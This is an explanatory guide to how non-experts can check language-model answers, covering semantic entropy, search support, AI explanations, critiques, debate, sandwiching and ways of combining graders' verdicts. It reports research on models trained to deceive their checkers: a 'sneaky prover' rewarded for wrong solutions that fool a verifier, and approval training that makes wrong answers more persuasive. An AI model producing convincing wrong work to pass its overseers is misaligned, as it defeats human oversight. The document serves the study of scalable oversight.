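Different wording can make consistent answers look inconsistent. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. In its simplest form, the measure is

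H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>

where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of answers with meaning i. Suppose someone asks ten times when the Royal Navy ordered a general issue of lemon juice. If all ten answers give the same year, H is 0. If five give one year, three another and two a third, H is 1.03. A grader doesn't need the formula to see that the second set needs checking.

More recent work applies the idea to individual claims in long answers and to several models at once. Agreement between models still doesn't guarantee accuracy. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports an audit in which more than 4% of the citations that at least three models agreed on were wrong.

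As with a web search, the question should not contain the answer that the grader is checking. Each attempt should start in a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer may repeat it. Rewording the question also helps show whether the answer depends on the phrasing.

Asking a model the same question again cannot expose an error that it makes every time. If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability q, the chance that k further answers all repeat it is q<sup>k</sup>. When q is 0.5, five further answers all repeat the error only 3% of the time. When q is 0.95, five all repeat it 77% of the time, and twenty all repeat it 36% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claims to arbitrary errors and exclude those a model has learned systematically, for example from false statements in its training text.

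Asking a different model can reveal a mistake only if that model does not share it. Models learn from much of the same text, so they may well share popular misconceptions. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to check a claim, but agreement only makes checking it less urgent.

### Making work easier to check

Developers can also train models to write solutions that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a small "verifier" model learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A more capable "prover" model writes the solutions, either as a helpful prover, rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, or as a sneaky prover, rewarded for wrong solutions that fool it. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

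The researchers also had people judge solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. So training against a small model made solutions easier or harder for people to check, depending on what the prover earned rewards for. The result for the sneaky prover agrees with the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which rewards for approval made wrong answers more convincing.

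The method needs training problems with known answers, since otherwise nobody can tell which solutions deserve the helpful prover's reward. The experiments used school-level maths, and Recchia and colleagues report that legibility improved but accuracy fell modestly. They also think it plausible that people will find solutions less legible as problems get harder, which would limit the benefit where non-experts most need it.

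Zhu and colleagues later found that wrong answers from better models tended to be harder to recognise, so better models will not necessarily be easier to check. A grader may do better to ask for things they can test: every intermediate figure with its unit, the code behind each calculation, and a list of assumptions.

### Errors these checks cannot reach

A grader could correct every inconsistency in the water accounts and still approve a false report. In the corrected version, leakage might be listed as 155 million litres, or 20% of the supply, and match all the other figures, even though the actual amount was different.

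Figures can agree with each other and still be wrong because they depend on a false premise. If the meter at the waterworks read too high, the true supply was less than 775 million litres, and every figure calculated from that reading is wrong.

A wrong method can look standard to a reader without subject knowledge. Water engineers know that subtracting metered use from supply overstates leaks, because the difference also includes theft, water for firefighting and water that worn meters fail to record. Leaks therefore took less than 155 million litres, but redoing the subtraction will produce the same wrong figure.

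Lowering the water pressure can reduce leakage without replacing any pipes. A report that recommends new pipes should probably discuss this option, but if it doesn't, a reader can't detect the omission from the text and arithmetic alone.

Some non-experts would think of the firefighters. Other errors are much harder to catch with common sense. For one part of *FindTheFlaws*, specialists in biology, chemistry and physics edited false solutions so that a non-expert would plausibly accept them even after searching the internet and checking the calculations. They revised most of the drafts a model had written for this purpose.

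Notes from step-by-step checking are still useful here because they show which premises and methods the grader has taken on trust. The grader can turn these into specific questions for an expert, such as "Does supply minus metered use measure leaks?" An expert can answer a question like this much faster than they could check the whole report, but the grader has to ask separately what the report has left out.

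## Using search results, AI explanations, critiques and debate

A grader who cannot settle a claim alone can ask a language model for help. The model can supply passages from a source, argue for and against the claim, list suspected errors or give a verdict. The table shows invented examples of such help for the false claim that the Royal Navy ordered a general issue of lemon juice in 1759 (the correct year is 1795).

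| Help | What the grader might see | What the grader still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Search results or passages | A paragraph from a naval history that gives the year as 1795 | Whether it describes the same order, and whether the source is reliable |
| Arguments on both sides, or a debate | One argument for 1759 and one against | Which argument is right |
| Critique | "The year is wrong. The order came in 1795." | Whether the supposed error is real |
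| Explanation with a verdict | "The claim is correct. The order followed Lind's book of 1753." | Whether to believe it |
| Verdict alone | "Correct (confidence 90%)" | Whether to accept it |

Help from the lower rows usually takes less time to use, but it gives the grader less to check if the model is wrong.

### Search results

Search results make people better at telling true answers from subtly false ones. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people rated the accuracy of answers from three language models from 1 to 5. One group saw only the question and answer, a second also saw Google's top three results, and a third ran a search themselves.

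| Answer | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Subtly false | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Glaringly false | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

The gap between people's ratings of true and subtly false answers was 0.32 without search results, 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. People who searched still rated the subtly false answers above the middle of the scale. Missing information explains few of these failures, because the results included a correct answer about 91% of the time.

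One subtly false answer was that swallowed gum can often block the intestines. A search may turn up rare cases of this, and a hurried grader could overlook the word "often" and take them as confirmation.

Searching can also increase trust in a wrong answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had participants research GPT-4's long answers online. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, yet afterwards they were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Some also had research guidance from GPT-4, which did not prevent the increase in confidence.

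### One set of answers, three kinds of support

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared a full document, short passages and AI explanations in one experiment. A language model had extracted facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three news articles about threatened animals. The researchers also had the model write plausible wrong versions, and about 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, the correct main finding was that feeding its predators cut nest predation from 53% to 22%. In the wrong version, feeding the predators raised breeding success by 35%.

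The 162 participants were members of the American public, in three groups of 54, and each judged up to 15 answers. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and the third had an explanation from a language model.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
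| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so someone who looked only at accuracy and speed might choose the explanations. The acceptance rates show why that could be a bad choice. If p is the share of wrong answers, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then

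accuracy = (1 − p)(1 − F) + pD

acceptance = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − D)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes F and gives

D = ½ [1 + (accuracy − acceptance) ÷ p]

For the explanation group, with p at exactly 0.30, this is ½ [1 + (0.808 − 0.865) ÷ 0.30], or about 41%. The same calculation for all three groups gives these results for 100 answers, 30 of them wrong:

| Support | Detection rate | Errors missed | False alarm rate | False alarms |
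|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 8 | 9% | 6 |
| Three passages | 81% | 6 | 16% | 11 |
| AI explanation | 41% | 18 | 2% | 1 |

People with explanations missed more than twice as many errors as people with the full article. Their overall accuracy hardly suffered because they also rejected very few correct answers. The estimates barely depend on the exact share of wrong answers. If it were 27% or 33%, the explanation group's detection rate would still be between 39% and 41%. In a separate analysis, Irons and colleagues found that people with explanations were significantly less accurate on the wrong answers than either of the other groups.

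If the groups kept the same detection and false alarm rates when only 5% of answers were wrong, the group with explanations would have the highest accuracy, 95%, despite missing the most errors. Accuracy would be 90% with the full article and 84% with passages.

Most of the difference seems to be in how readily people flagged an answer, with explanations mainly making them more reluctant to do so. Calculated from the group averages, sensitivity (d′) was between 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups, while the criterion (c) was 0.35 with the full article and 1.15 with explanations.

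Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The participants therefore took one-sided arguments for independent checks. The model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead. The researchers kept these explanations, which may account for many of the errors that people caught. A model actually asked to check the answer would probably mislead people less often. The 41% figure is therefore not a general estimate, but it is a good reason to be wary of asking a chatbot why its answer is right.

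Passages gave a better balance of speed and accuracy than explanations. Over 100 answers, graders using passages would save about 21 minutes compared with using the full article and miss no more errors, but they would raise five more false alarms. Graders using explanations would save about 34 minutes but miss ten more errors. The false alarms with passages may have occurred because some paragraphs left out the supporting sentence and participants could not open the rest of the article. A grader who can open it should do so before flagging a claim as unsupported. Checking the full article matters most for lists and summaries, where accuracy was lower with either passages or explanations, although only the difference for explanations was statistically significant.

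### Convincing explanations that are wrong

An explanation helps people when it is right and misleads them when it is wrong, so its average effect depends on how often the model is right. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured the two effects separately. They asked 80 people to judge claims that others had based on Wikipedia and written to be hard to verify. Half the claims were false. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, an old model that was right about 78% of the claims. The table shows how many claims people judged correctly, including a comparison group that judged the same claims without an explanation.

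| Help | Claims the model explained correctly | Claims the model explained wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People's overall accuracy was 74% with explanations, 73% with passages and 59% without help. They took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half minutes with passages. But copying the model's verdict every time would have scored 78%, so reading the explanations did not help people pick out the model's mistakes.

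When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. In one explanation, a claim about a judge's burial was marked false, but the details that followed confirmed it. Wen and colleagues found that training models for human approval can remove such contradictions, so looking for them is a poor defence against more polished models.

Adding passages to the explanation did not clearly solve the problem. Of the claims that the AI had explained wrongly, people with both judged 43% correctly, compared with 54% for people with passages alone, and they took slightly longer. With 16 people in each group, the difference in accuracy could be chance. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that a grader with the evidence will use it to overrule a persuasive explanation.

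In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of an AI assistant's help cause problems for people checking facts. Their assistant split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. They showed different parts of this output to different groups of online workers. The main comparison used 280 sentences from Gemini's answers on which the assistant was least confident. People without help judged 69.3% of these correctly.

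Only the version that showed search results with selected quotations, without reasoning or a verdict, improved accuracy significantly, to 73.3%. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, this version raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% without help. The quotations were apparently still useful when the assistant had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

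People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts reached about 85% accuracy when it was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. A verdict alone had no significant harmful effect, but a verdict with a confidence score did, so the supporting details seem to be part of what persuades people.

Jain and colleagues later repeated the test with the same pool of workers, whose unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, the quotations no longer helped, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores now made people less accurate overall. Help that works for beginners may therefore need to be tested again after a few weeks.

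### Offering several possible answers

A model can also show its two or three best answers without saying which it prefers, to encourage people to compare them. The results are disappointing. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people two answers with short explanations on questions where the model was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came where the model's suggestions were right, and accuracy did not improve significantly where the model was wrong.

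In a larger study, seeing an AI's possible answers made people less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, some factual and others about deception, unsafe plans or values. On the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, the majority answer of three people was right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% of the time when people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order. Overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% without help and 61.7% with it) because people did better with help on the questions that Sonnet got right.

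The comparison was observational, so something other than the help may explain part of the loss. The assistant also had no web search, whereas the version of Sonnet that supplied the comparison answers on the factual questions did. But people often failed to choose a correct option they were shown. On one set of questions about deception, when the model's top choice was wrong and another option was right, only 11% of the people who chose a listed option picked the right one. They did not know the model's top choice, so something other than knowing it must have persuaded them.

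### Critiques

A critique points to a supposed error instead of defending the work. This helps graders who rarely flag anything by drawing their attention to claims they would otherwise have passed over. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries, and people who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws. That is a large benefit, but it could still leave most errors undetected, for example by raising the detection rate from 20% to 30%.

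Critics also invent errors. *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code. CriticGPT was better than individual people at finding bugs, but it also reported bugs that did not exist, and more thorough critics tended to report more of these. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer imaginary bugs than it did alone, but Jain and colleagues note that the combination did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

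Programmers can often test a supposed bug by running the code. A non-expert who reads that a drug dose is wrong can't test the claim that way, and may change a true statement because the objection sounds knowledgeable. In Cecil and Freedman's medical study, the comments changed many verdicts, even among doctors.

Critiques can still save a lot of checking. Suppose a report has 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong, and a critic flags 70% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones. The grader would then have 35 real errors and about 48 false alarms to check. At two minutes each, this would take under three hours, compared with 33 hours for the whole report. The other 15 errors would remain among the roughly 917 unflagged claims, so 1.6% of those would be wrong, compared with 5% of the original report.

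### Debate

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers in front of a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They hoped that a false argument would be easier to expose than to defend, because the opponent can point to its weakest step. A typical debate goes as follows:

1. The organiser gives each debater one of two answers to defend, such as 1759 and 1795.
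2. Both debaters write an opening argument without seeing the other's.
3. Each reads what the other wrote and replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The judge reads the exchange, chooses an answer and states how confident they are.

Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who defends the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. If judges do better with two debaters than with one adviser, the opposition between the debaters is probably helping the judges.

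Early results depended heavily on what the debaters knew. In experiments by Parrish and colleagues (2022), short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) gave the debaters a text that the judges could not read, and judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024) used a similar arrangement in *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. When a stronger model was the only adviser, judges became less accurate because they agreed with it more often, whichever answer it defended.

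When an equally persuasive opponent can reply, persuasiveness may therefore do less harm than it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, and may even help.

However, not every grading task involves a text that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues (2024) with language models as judges, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters lacked this advantage. A grader who can open the cited source may therefore gain little from a debate about what it contains.

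Two recent studies tested debate on subjects people already had opinions or misconceptions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The researchers chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds in turns of at most 100 words.

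Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The debate result is encouraging because the judges had to overcome their own misconceptions. But judging from the percentages, there were only about 92 judges, so the margin of error on the final figure is about ten points either way. With two answers to choose from, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. When Carro and colleagues asked judges about a related claim that the debaters had not discussed, the improvement was smaller and not significant.

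One group in the study by Jain and colleagues saw a shorter format, with one complete argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. This group did no better than people without help, and significantly worse than people who saw only search results and quotations. The two arguments didn't help when the assistant was right or do harm when it was wrong, so people may have ignored them.

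Debate also takes time. Six turns of 100 words take about two and a half minutes to read, so reading debates on all 700 claims in a long report would take nearly 30 hours. Debate makes more sense for a few important claims that have two clear alternatives and that no source has settled.

### Testing non-experts against experts

Testing whether any of this help works requires someone who knows the right answers. Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models*, were the first to test "sandwiching", a solution proposed by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. It needs a model that knows more than the non-experts but less than the experts. The non-experts work with the model without expert help, and the researchers compare their answers with the experts' answers. The researchers can then change the method and try again. The later studies of assistance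 and debate use much the same logic.

Bowman and colleagues had people discuss difficult questions with an unreliable chatbot. Together they answered more accurately than either the people or the chatbot did alone. The participants described cross-examining the chatbot and asking it for specific information, which suggested that ordinary conversation might be enough to expose its errors.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest a simpler explanation. People may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and trusted the model otherwise. If someone knows 30% of the answers, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer, this strategy gives 79% accuracy (30% + 70% × 70%). That is better than the model alone, even though the person has not detected any errors by questioning the model's answers. The advantage disappears if a newer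 model correctly answers every question the person can.

On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This is no evidence that cross-examination exposed the errors. It also does not prove that conversation misled people, because they probably talk for longer about questions they find hard.

In a new experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know and that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Half of the 192 participants read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. Reading the arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but it helped on questions where GPT-4's own answer was wrong. In the study by Si and colleagues, people who saw arguments for and against similarly did better when the model was wrong but worse when it was right.

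A supervisor can run a small version of this test before adopting any kind of help. An expert marks the errors in some of the model's reports, non-experts check the same reports with and without the help, and the supervisor compares the detection and false alarm rates. The non-experts should not have seen the reports before, and should know as little about the subject as the eventual graders will.

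### What to show the grader, and when

Graders should normally see the evidence first, with the model's verdict hidden, so that they can record their own verdict, including "cannot tell", before they see any advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To trust or to think* that this kind of step can reduce over-reliance. Graders will still lack subject knowledge, so a first verdict may be little more than a guess. But the supervisor can use the record to see how often advice changes a verdict and whether the change is usually for the better.

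Arguments for and against a claim are most useful for identifying which facts to look up. One false claim in the study by Si and colleagues was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers in career wins. The model's argument for the claim ranked him third, and its argument against ranked him fifth. Many participants in such cases chose the side that seemed more convincing, but the arguments disagreed about his exact rank, which a list of managers by number of wins would have settled.

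Every flag from a model should come with a quoted passage. The grader can search the source for the exact words, which exposes an invented quotation, and then read the surrounding text to see whether it contradicts the claim. This second step matters because quotations often made wrong explanations convincing to participants in the same study. If the model flags a contradiction, it can quote the two conflicting sentences, and if it flags an invalid step, it can write out the calculation. If it can provide neither a quotation nor a calculation, the grader should treat the flag as a question for an expert.

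Graders should use a model to find possible errors, not to confirm that the work is correct. A false flag takes a few minutes to check properly, whereas a false assurance may mean that nobody looks at the claim again. It is therefore safer to prompt the model with "list the claims most likely to be wrong, with the passage that contradicts each" than with "is this report accurate?", and graders should not treat the absence of flags as approval.

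### Whether a person still adds anything

On many of these tasks, the model does better than the people checking it. GPT-5 found over three times as many errors in the medical answers as individual annotators did. In the DeepMind study, the assistant judged 87.7% of all sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several people. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI alone did better than people alone, adding people usually made the result worse.

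This is a strong argument against the common practice of having a person read the model's verdict and then give a final one. It is a weaker argument against using people where their mistakes differ from the model's. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the questions, and unaided people were right on another 12.7% that Sonnet got wrong. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right on 78.0%. A second model would have helped less, because its errors overlapped more with Sonnet's.

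However, nobody always knows whether to believe the people or the model. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between them, most based on how confident each was. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of whichever was better alone.

Jain and colleagues had more success with a simple rule on a narrower task. They kept the assistant's verdict when it was confident. For the other 280 sentences, they used the majority verdict of several people, who saw only search results and quotations. Accuracy over all 1,918 sentences rose from 87.7% to 91.3%, which means that having people check 15% of the sentences removed nearly 30% of the wrong verdicts.

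The published percentages also imply that about three-quarters of the remaining mistakes were in sentences where the assistant's confidence was high and which nobody had checked. A person's time is therefore best spent on the claims where a model's confidence is low and the errors it proposes, with some left for a random sample of its high-confidence claims.

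## Combining graders, settling disagreements and calling in experts

When several people check the same report, someone has to combine their flags into a single list of errors, often by majority vote. But if each grader misses most of the errors, a majority vote finds fewer of them than one grader working alone.

### Majority vote and any-flag rules

Take again the report with 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrong, and a grader who catches 20% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct claims. Three such graders now check the report independently. Under majority vote, a claim counts as an error if at least two of them flag it. For a wrong claim, the chance of this is

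3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

so the group finds about 5 of the 50 errors. An any-flag rule keeps every claim that at least one grader flagged. The chance of that is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, which gives about 24 errors.

| Rule | Errors found | False alarms | Claims on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 10 | 9.5 | 19.5 |
| Majority of three | 5 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| Any of three | 24 | 28 | 53 |
| Majority of five | 3 | less than 0.1 | 3 |
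| Any of five | 34 | 47 | 80 |

A majority vote raises the detection rate only if each grader catches more than half the errors. Below that level, adding graders lowers the rate.

A claim that exactly one of the three graders flagged has a 41% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% for a claim picked at random. A majority vote would discard these claims. But more than half of the 53 claims flagged by at least one grader are correct, so the flagged claims need a second check. In the hotel study by Schmidtová and colleagues, experts found no error in about half of the marked passages, and the researchers suspected that crowd workers had flagged information because they couldn't find it quickly in a long source. An adjudicator who correctly judges 90% of the wrong claims and 90% of the correct ones would end up with 22 real errors and 3 false alarms.

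Experiments with AI judges show a similar pattern. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had panels of language models mark faulty steps in long solutions to maths problems. Majority vote had a precision of 86% to 93% but found only 38% to 63% of the faulty steps. When the models discussed their findings instead, four mixed panels found 75% to 87% of the faulty steps, with a precision of 78% to 80%. Counting a step as faulty if any model flagged it gave most of the same benefit, and did better than discussion on two of six panels.

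Majority vote did poorly partly because the models often did not mark exactly the same step. Human graders should therefore work from the same numbered list of claims, so that two people who notice the same flaw record it in the same place. Pooling also had an advantage in this test because about 42% of the steps were wrong. In a report with few errors, a larger share of the pooled flags would be false alarms.

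Majority vote works better when graders are usually right about both true and false claims. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is the best possible rule only when graders' error rates fall within certain limits, and that these limits depend on how common each verdict is.

A more flexible method, Dawid–Skene, estimates how often each grader misses errors and raises false alarms, then uses those rates to weight their verdicts. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated graders who made different kinds of mistake at different rates. With three graders per item, Dawid–Skene labelled 88.1% of items correctly, compared with 79.4% for majority vote. The method needs many verdicts from each grader, and its usual form assumes that graders' mistakes are independent. If every grader misses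 the same error, the method will also treat the claim as correct.

### When graders miss the same errors

Graders with similar knowledge tend to overlook the same errors. Suppose 25 of the 50 errors can't be spotted without subject knowledge, and each grader catches 40% of the other 25. Each grader still finds 10 errors on average, but adding graders soon stops helping.

| Graders, any-flag rule | Errors found if misses are independent | Errors found if half the errors are invisible |
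|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 20 |
| 5 | 34 | 23 |
| 10 | 45 | 25 |

With three graders, a majority vote would find about 9 errors instead of 5, because the graders now agree more often on the easy ones. A supervisor who sees this agreement could easily conclude that the checking is going well.

The medical study by Cecil and Freedman shows how many errors annotators can all miss. No first-pass annotator had flagged 424 of the 834 sections in the adjudicators' pool, and medical experts found errors in all but 142 of the 834. Even if all 142 error-free sections were among the unflagged ones, the annotators missed at least 282 errors, or about 40% of those eventually recorded. Some sections had only one annotator, so not all of these were shared misses, but an any-flag rule would have caught none of them.

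Repeating the same check can still help when some misses are due to chance. Wang and colleagues combined three separate runs of one model, gpt-oss-120b, into a panel. The panel scored 82.3 out of 100 on the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of correct steps accepted, compared with 69.3 for the best single run. A similar panel of a weaker model, qwen3.6-27b, gained almost as much but reached only 72.5. The extra runs caught errors that the model could sometimes find, but they did not make up for weaker ability.

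If a supervisor has three graders, it seems sensible to give them different jobs. One could check sources, another calculations, and the third the wording and the steps of the argument. Each should still have time to read the whole report, since some errors won't show up in any one of these checks.

### Why averaging works for marks

Using several graders helps more clearly with scoring than with finding errors. One examiner may be too generous and another too harsh, and averaging their marks partly evens this out. Averaging doesn't make up for errors that graders miss, and it can hide one that a grader caught. If three graders give a report 9, 9 and 6 out of 10, and the third found a dangerous mistake, the average of 8 gives no sign of it.

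The most extensive evidence comes from the study mentioned earlier, which tested whether the pooled marks of less experienced examiners can be as good as a principal examiner's. It covered 724 exam papers from the OCR board between 2015 and 2018, with 10,786 scripts and 20,827 assistant examiners. Senior examiners set an official mark for each script, and at least five assistants marked it without knowing that mark. The analysis averaged the assistants' first attempts, including those of assistants the board later stopped from marking.

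The study tested how well each mark correlated with the same pupil's results in other assessments that summer, which avoided assuming that the senior examiner was right.

| Subject | Papers | Senior examiner's mark | Average of assistants' marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and maths | 302 | 0.788 | 0.793 |
| Modern languages | 33 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Other subjects, including humanities | 389 | 0.744 | 0.771 |
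| All papers | 724 | 0.761 | 0.778 |

The assistants' average did slightly better overall than the senior examiner. The gain was largest in subjects with more essays, where examiners' opinions differ more, and tiny in science and maths. A single assistant did noticeably worse than the senior examiner, the average of two did almost as well, and the average of three or more tended to do better.

However, a mark can predict a pupil's other results without being more accurate. Assistants may, for example, respond more to signs of general ability, such as good writing. The researchers considered this explanation far-fetched, but it matters for machine-written work, which can be well written and still wrong. The assistants were also trained examiners with a mark scheme, so the result does not show that three people without subject knowledge can replace an expert.

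For decades, exam boards have considered double marking, in which two examiners mark every script independently. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) found strong evidence for it in studies from the 1940s to the 1980s. In one, four teachers marked biology essays by 290 pupils. The average correlation was 0.64 between individual teachers' marks and 0.84 between the averages of pairs. More recent studies, including one with 512,224 marks from live examinations, found much smaller benefits. Ofqual suggests that changes in the exams may explain the difference.

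In 2016, Ofqual estimated that double marking would give the correct English grade to about one more pupil in every 100, according to Dickens in *Half of English Literature exam papers not given ‘correct’ grade, Ofqual finds*. Bringing in a third examiner when the first two differed widely would raise this to about four in 100, but would require at least 2.5 times as many examiners. Recruiting so many could also lower the quality of marking. On a 16-mark business studies question, double marking made a correct grade about 2 percentage points less likely.

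### Whether the second grader should see the first verdict

A second opinion is less useful if it copies the first. Fearnley (2005), in *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE*, had examiners mark the same 100 scripts in each of two subjects. Some marked clean copies, while others could see their partner's marks and comments. Fearnley then measured how much closer a pair's average mark was than a single examiner's mark to that of a senior examiner working independently.

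| Pairs chosen by past performance | English, out of 54 | Business studies, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Both marked clean scripts | 0.6 marks closer | 0.6 marks closer |
| Second examiner saw the first one's marks | 0.4 marks closer | No gain |

The two conditions involved different examiners, so the comparison isn't exact. But examiners who saw their partner's marks also tended to agree with them very closely, which suggests that the marks influenced them. Pairs chosen at random gained 0.8 marks on clean scripts and pairs chosen by past performance gained 0.7, so there seems little reason to match graders carefully.

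Errors flagged earlier can still help a reviewer. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators corrected other people's lists of errors in machine translations. The translators removed 21% to 25% of the listed errors and added new ones equal to 55% to 59% of the original number. Even translators who reviewed their own lists added 30% to 41%, so part of the benefit came from reading the text again.

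To see whether the translators trusted the lists too much, Riley and colleagues added false errors to some lists. On average, translators left 13% of these errors unchanged in Chinese–English translations and 25% in English–German ones. One translator left 79%, which would be a serious problem if that person were the only adjudicator, and the averages don't show it.

These results suggest that the initial graders should work separately, because their job is to find different errors. The adjudicator can see their comments, but only after giving a first verdict.

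### An adjudication procedure

Cecil and Freedman's study is a useful model. Their adjudicators saw the question and the relevant section, and could open the whole answer. After giving a first verdict, they read comments that did not reveal whether a person or GPT-5 had written them. Fact-checkers also had to supply a web address and copy out one to six sentences that supported their verdict. If their verdicts on the section and on the comments seemed to conflict, the form prompted them to revise or explain them.

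The form for medical experts should change how it collects verdicts after showing the comments. It prompted only experts who had initially found no error or needed to do research to give a new verdict. Those who had already found an error could revise their answer only by going back on their own initiative. The comments were therefore more likely to increase the number of errors reported than to reduce it.

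A supervisor could adapt the procedure as follows:

1. Give the adjudicator the claim, the surrounding paragraph and any cited source. Don't say how many graders flagged it, and mix in some claims that nobody flagged.
2. Ask for a first verdict of "wrong", "correct" or "cannot tell".
3. Show the graders' comments without names.
4. Ask for a final verdict in every case, with a quoted passage or a calculation. A grader's comment does not count as evidence.
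5. If the verdict is "wrong", ask for the correct statement.
6. Have a second adjudicator independently judge the most important claims and a sample of the others. If they disagree, each reads the other's evidence and decides again.

The fifth step matters because two people can agree that a passage is wrong but disagree about why, and a single verdict on the whole passage doesn't record that disagreement. One chatbot told the parent of a girl with cystic fibrosis that the disease typically requires 200% to 300% of standard calories, and also described a drink marketed to people with diabetes as specific to cystic fibrosis. Both adjudicators recorded a major error. But the fact-checker cited a children's hospital that recommends 30% to 50% more calories for many teenagers with the disease, while the medical expert wrote that many children need two to three times the usual amount.

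When two adjudicators disagreed, Cecil and Freedman left the section out of the reference labels. That makes sense for a test of error detectors, but someone using a report can't ignore its disputed claims. If the adjudicators still disagree after exchanging evidence, the claim should go to an expert.

Letting graders defend their flags can also help. Wang and colleagues compared a moderator that merged the judges' lists alone with one that led a discussion between the judges. Replacing the moderator changed the open-weight panels' scores by 6.1 to 6.4 points when it merged the lists alone and by 2.6 to 3.7 points when it led a discussion. The judges and moderators were models, but a person who merges lists alone may have a similarly large influence on the result.

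### Which claims need an expert

Four situations justify asking an expert, even if the other graders are careful. The examples in the table are invented, except the one about calories.

| Reason | Example | Question for the expert |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict is still "cannot tell" after a search | No major clinic mentions a blood test that the report recommends | Does this test exist, and what is it for? |
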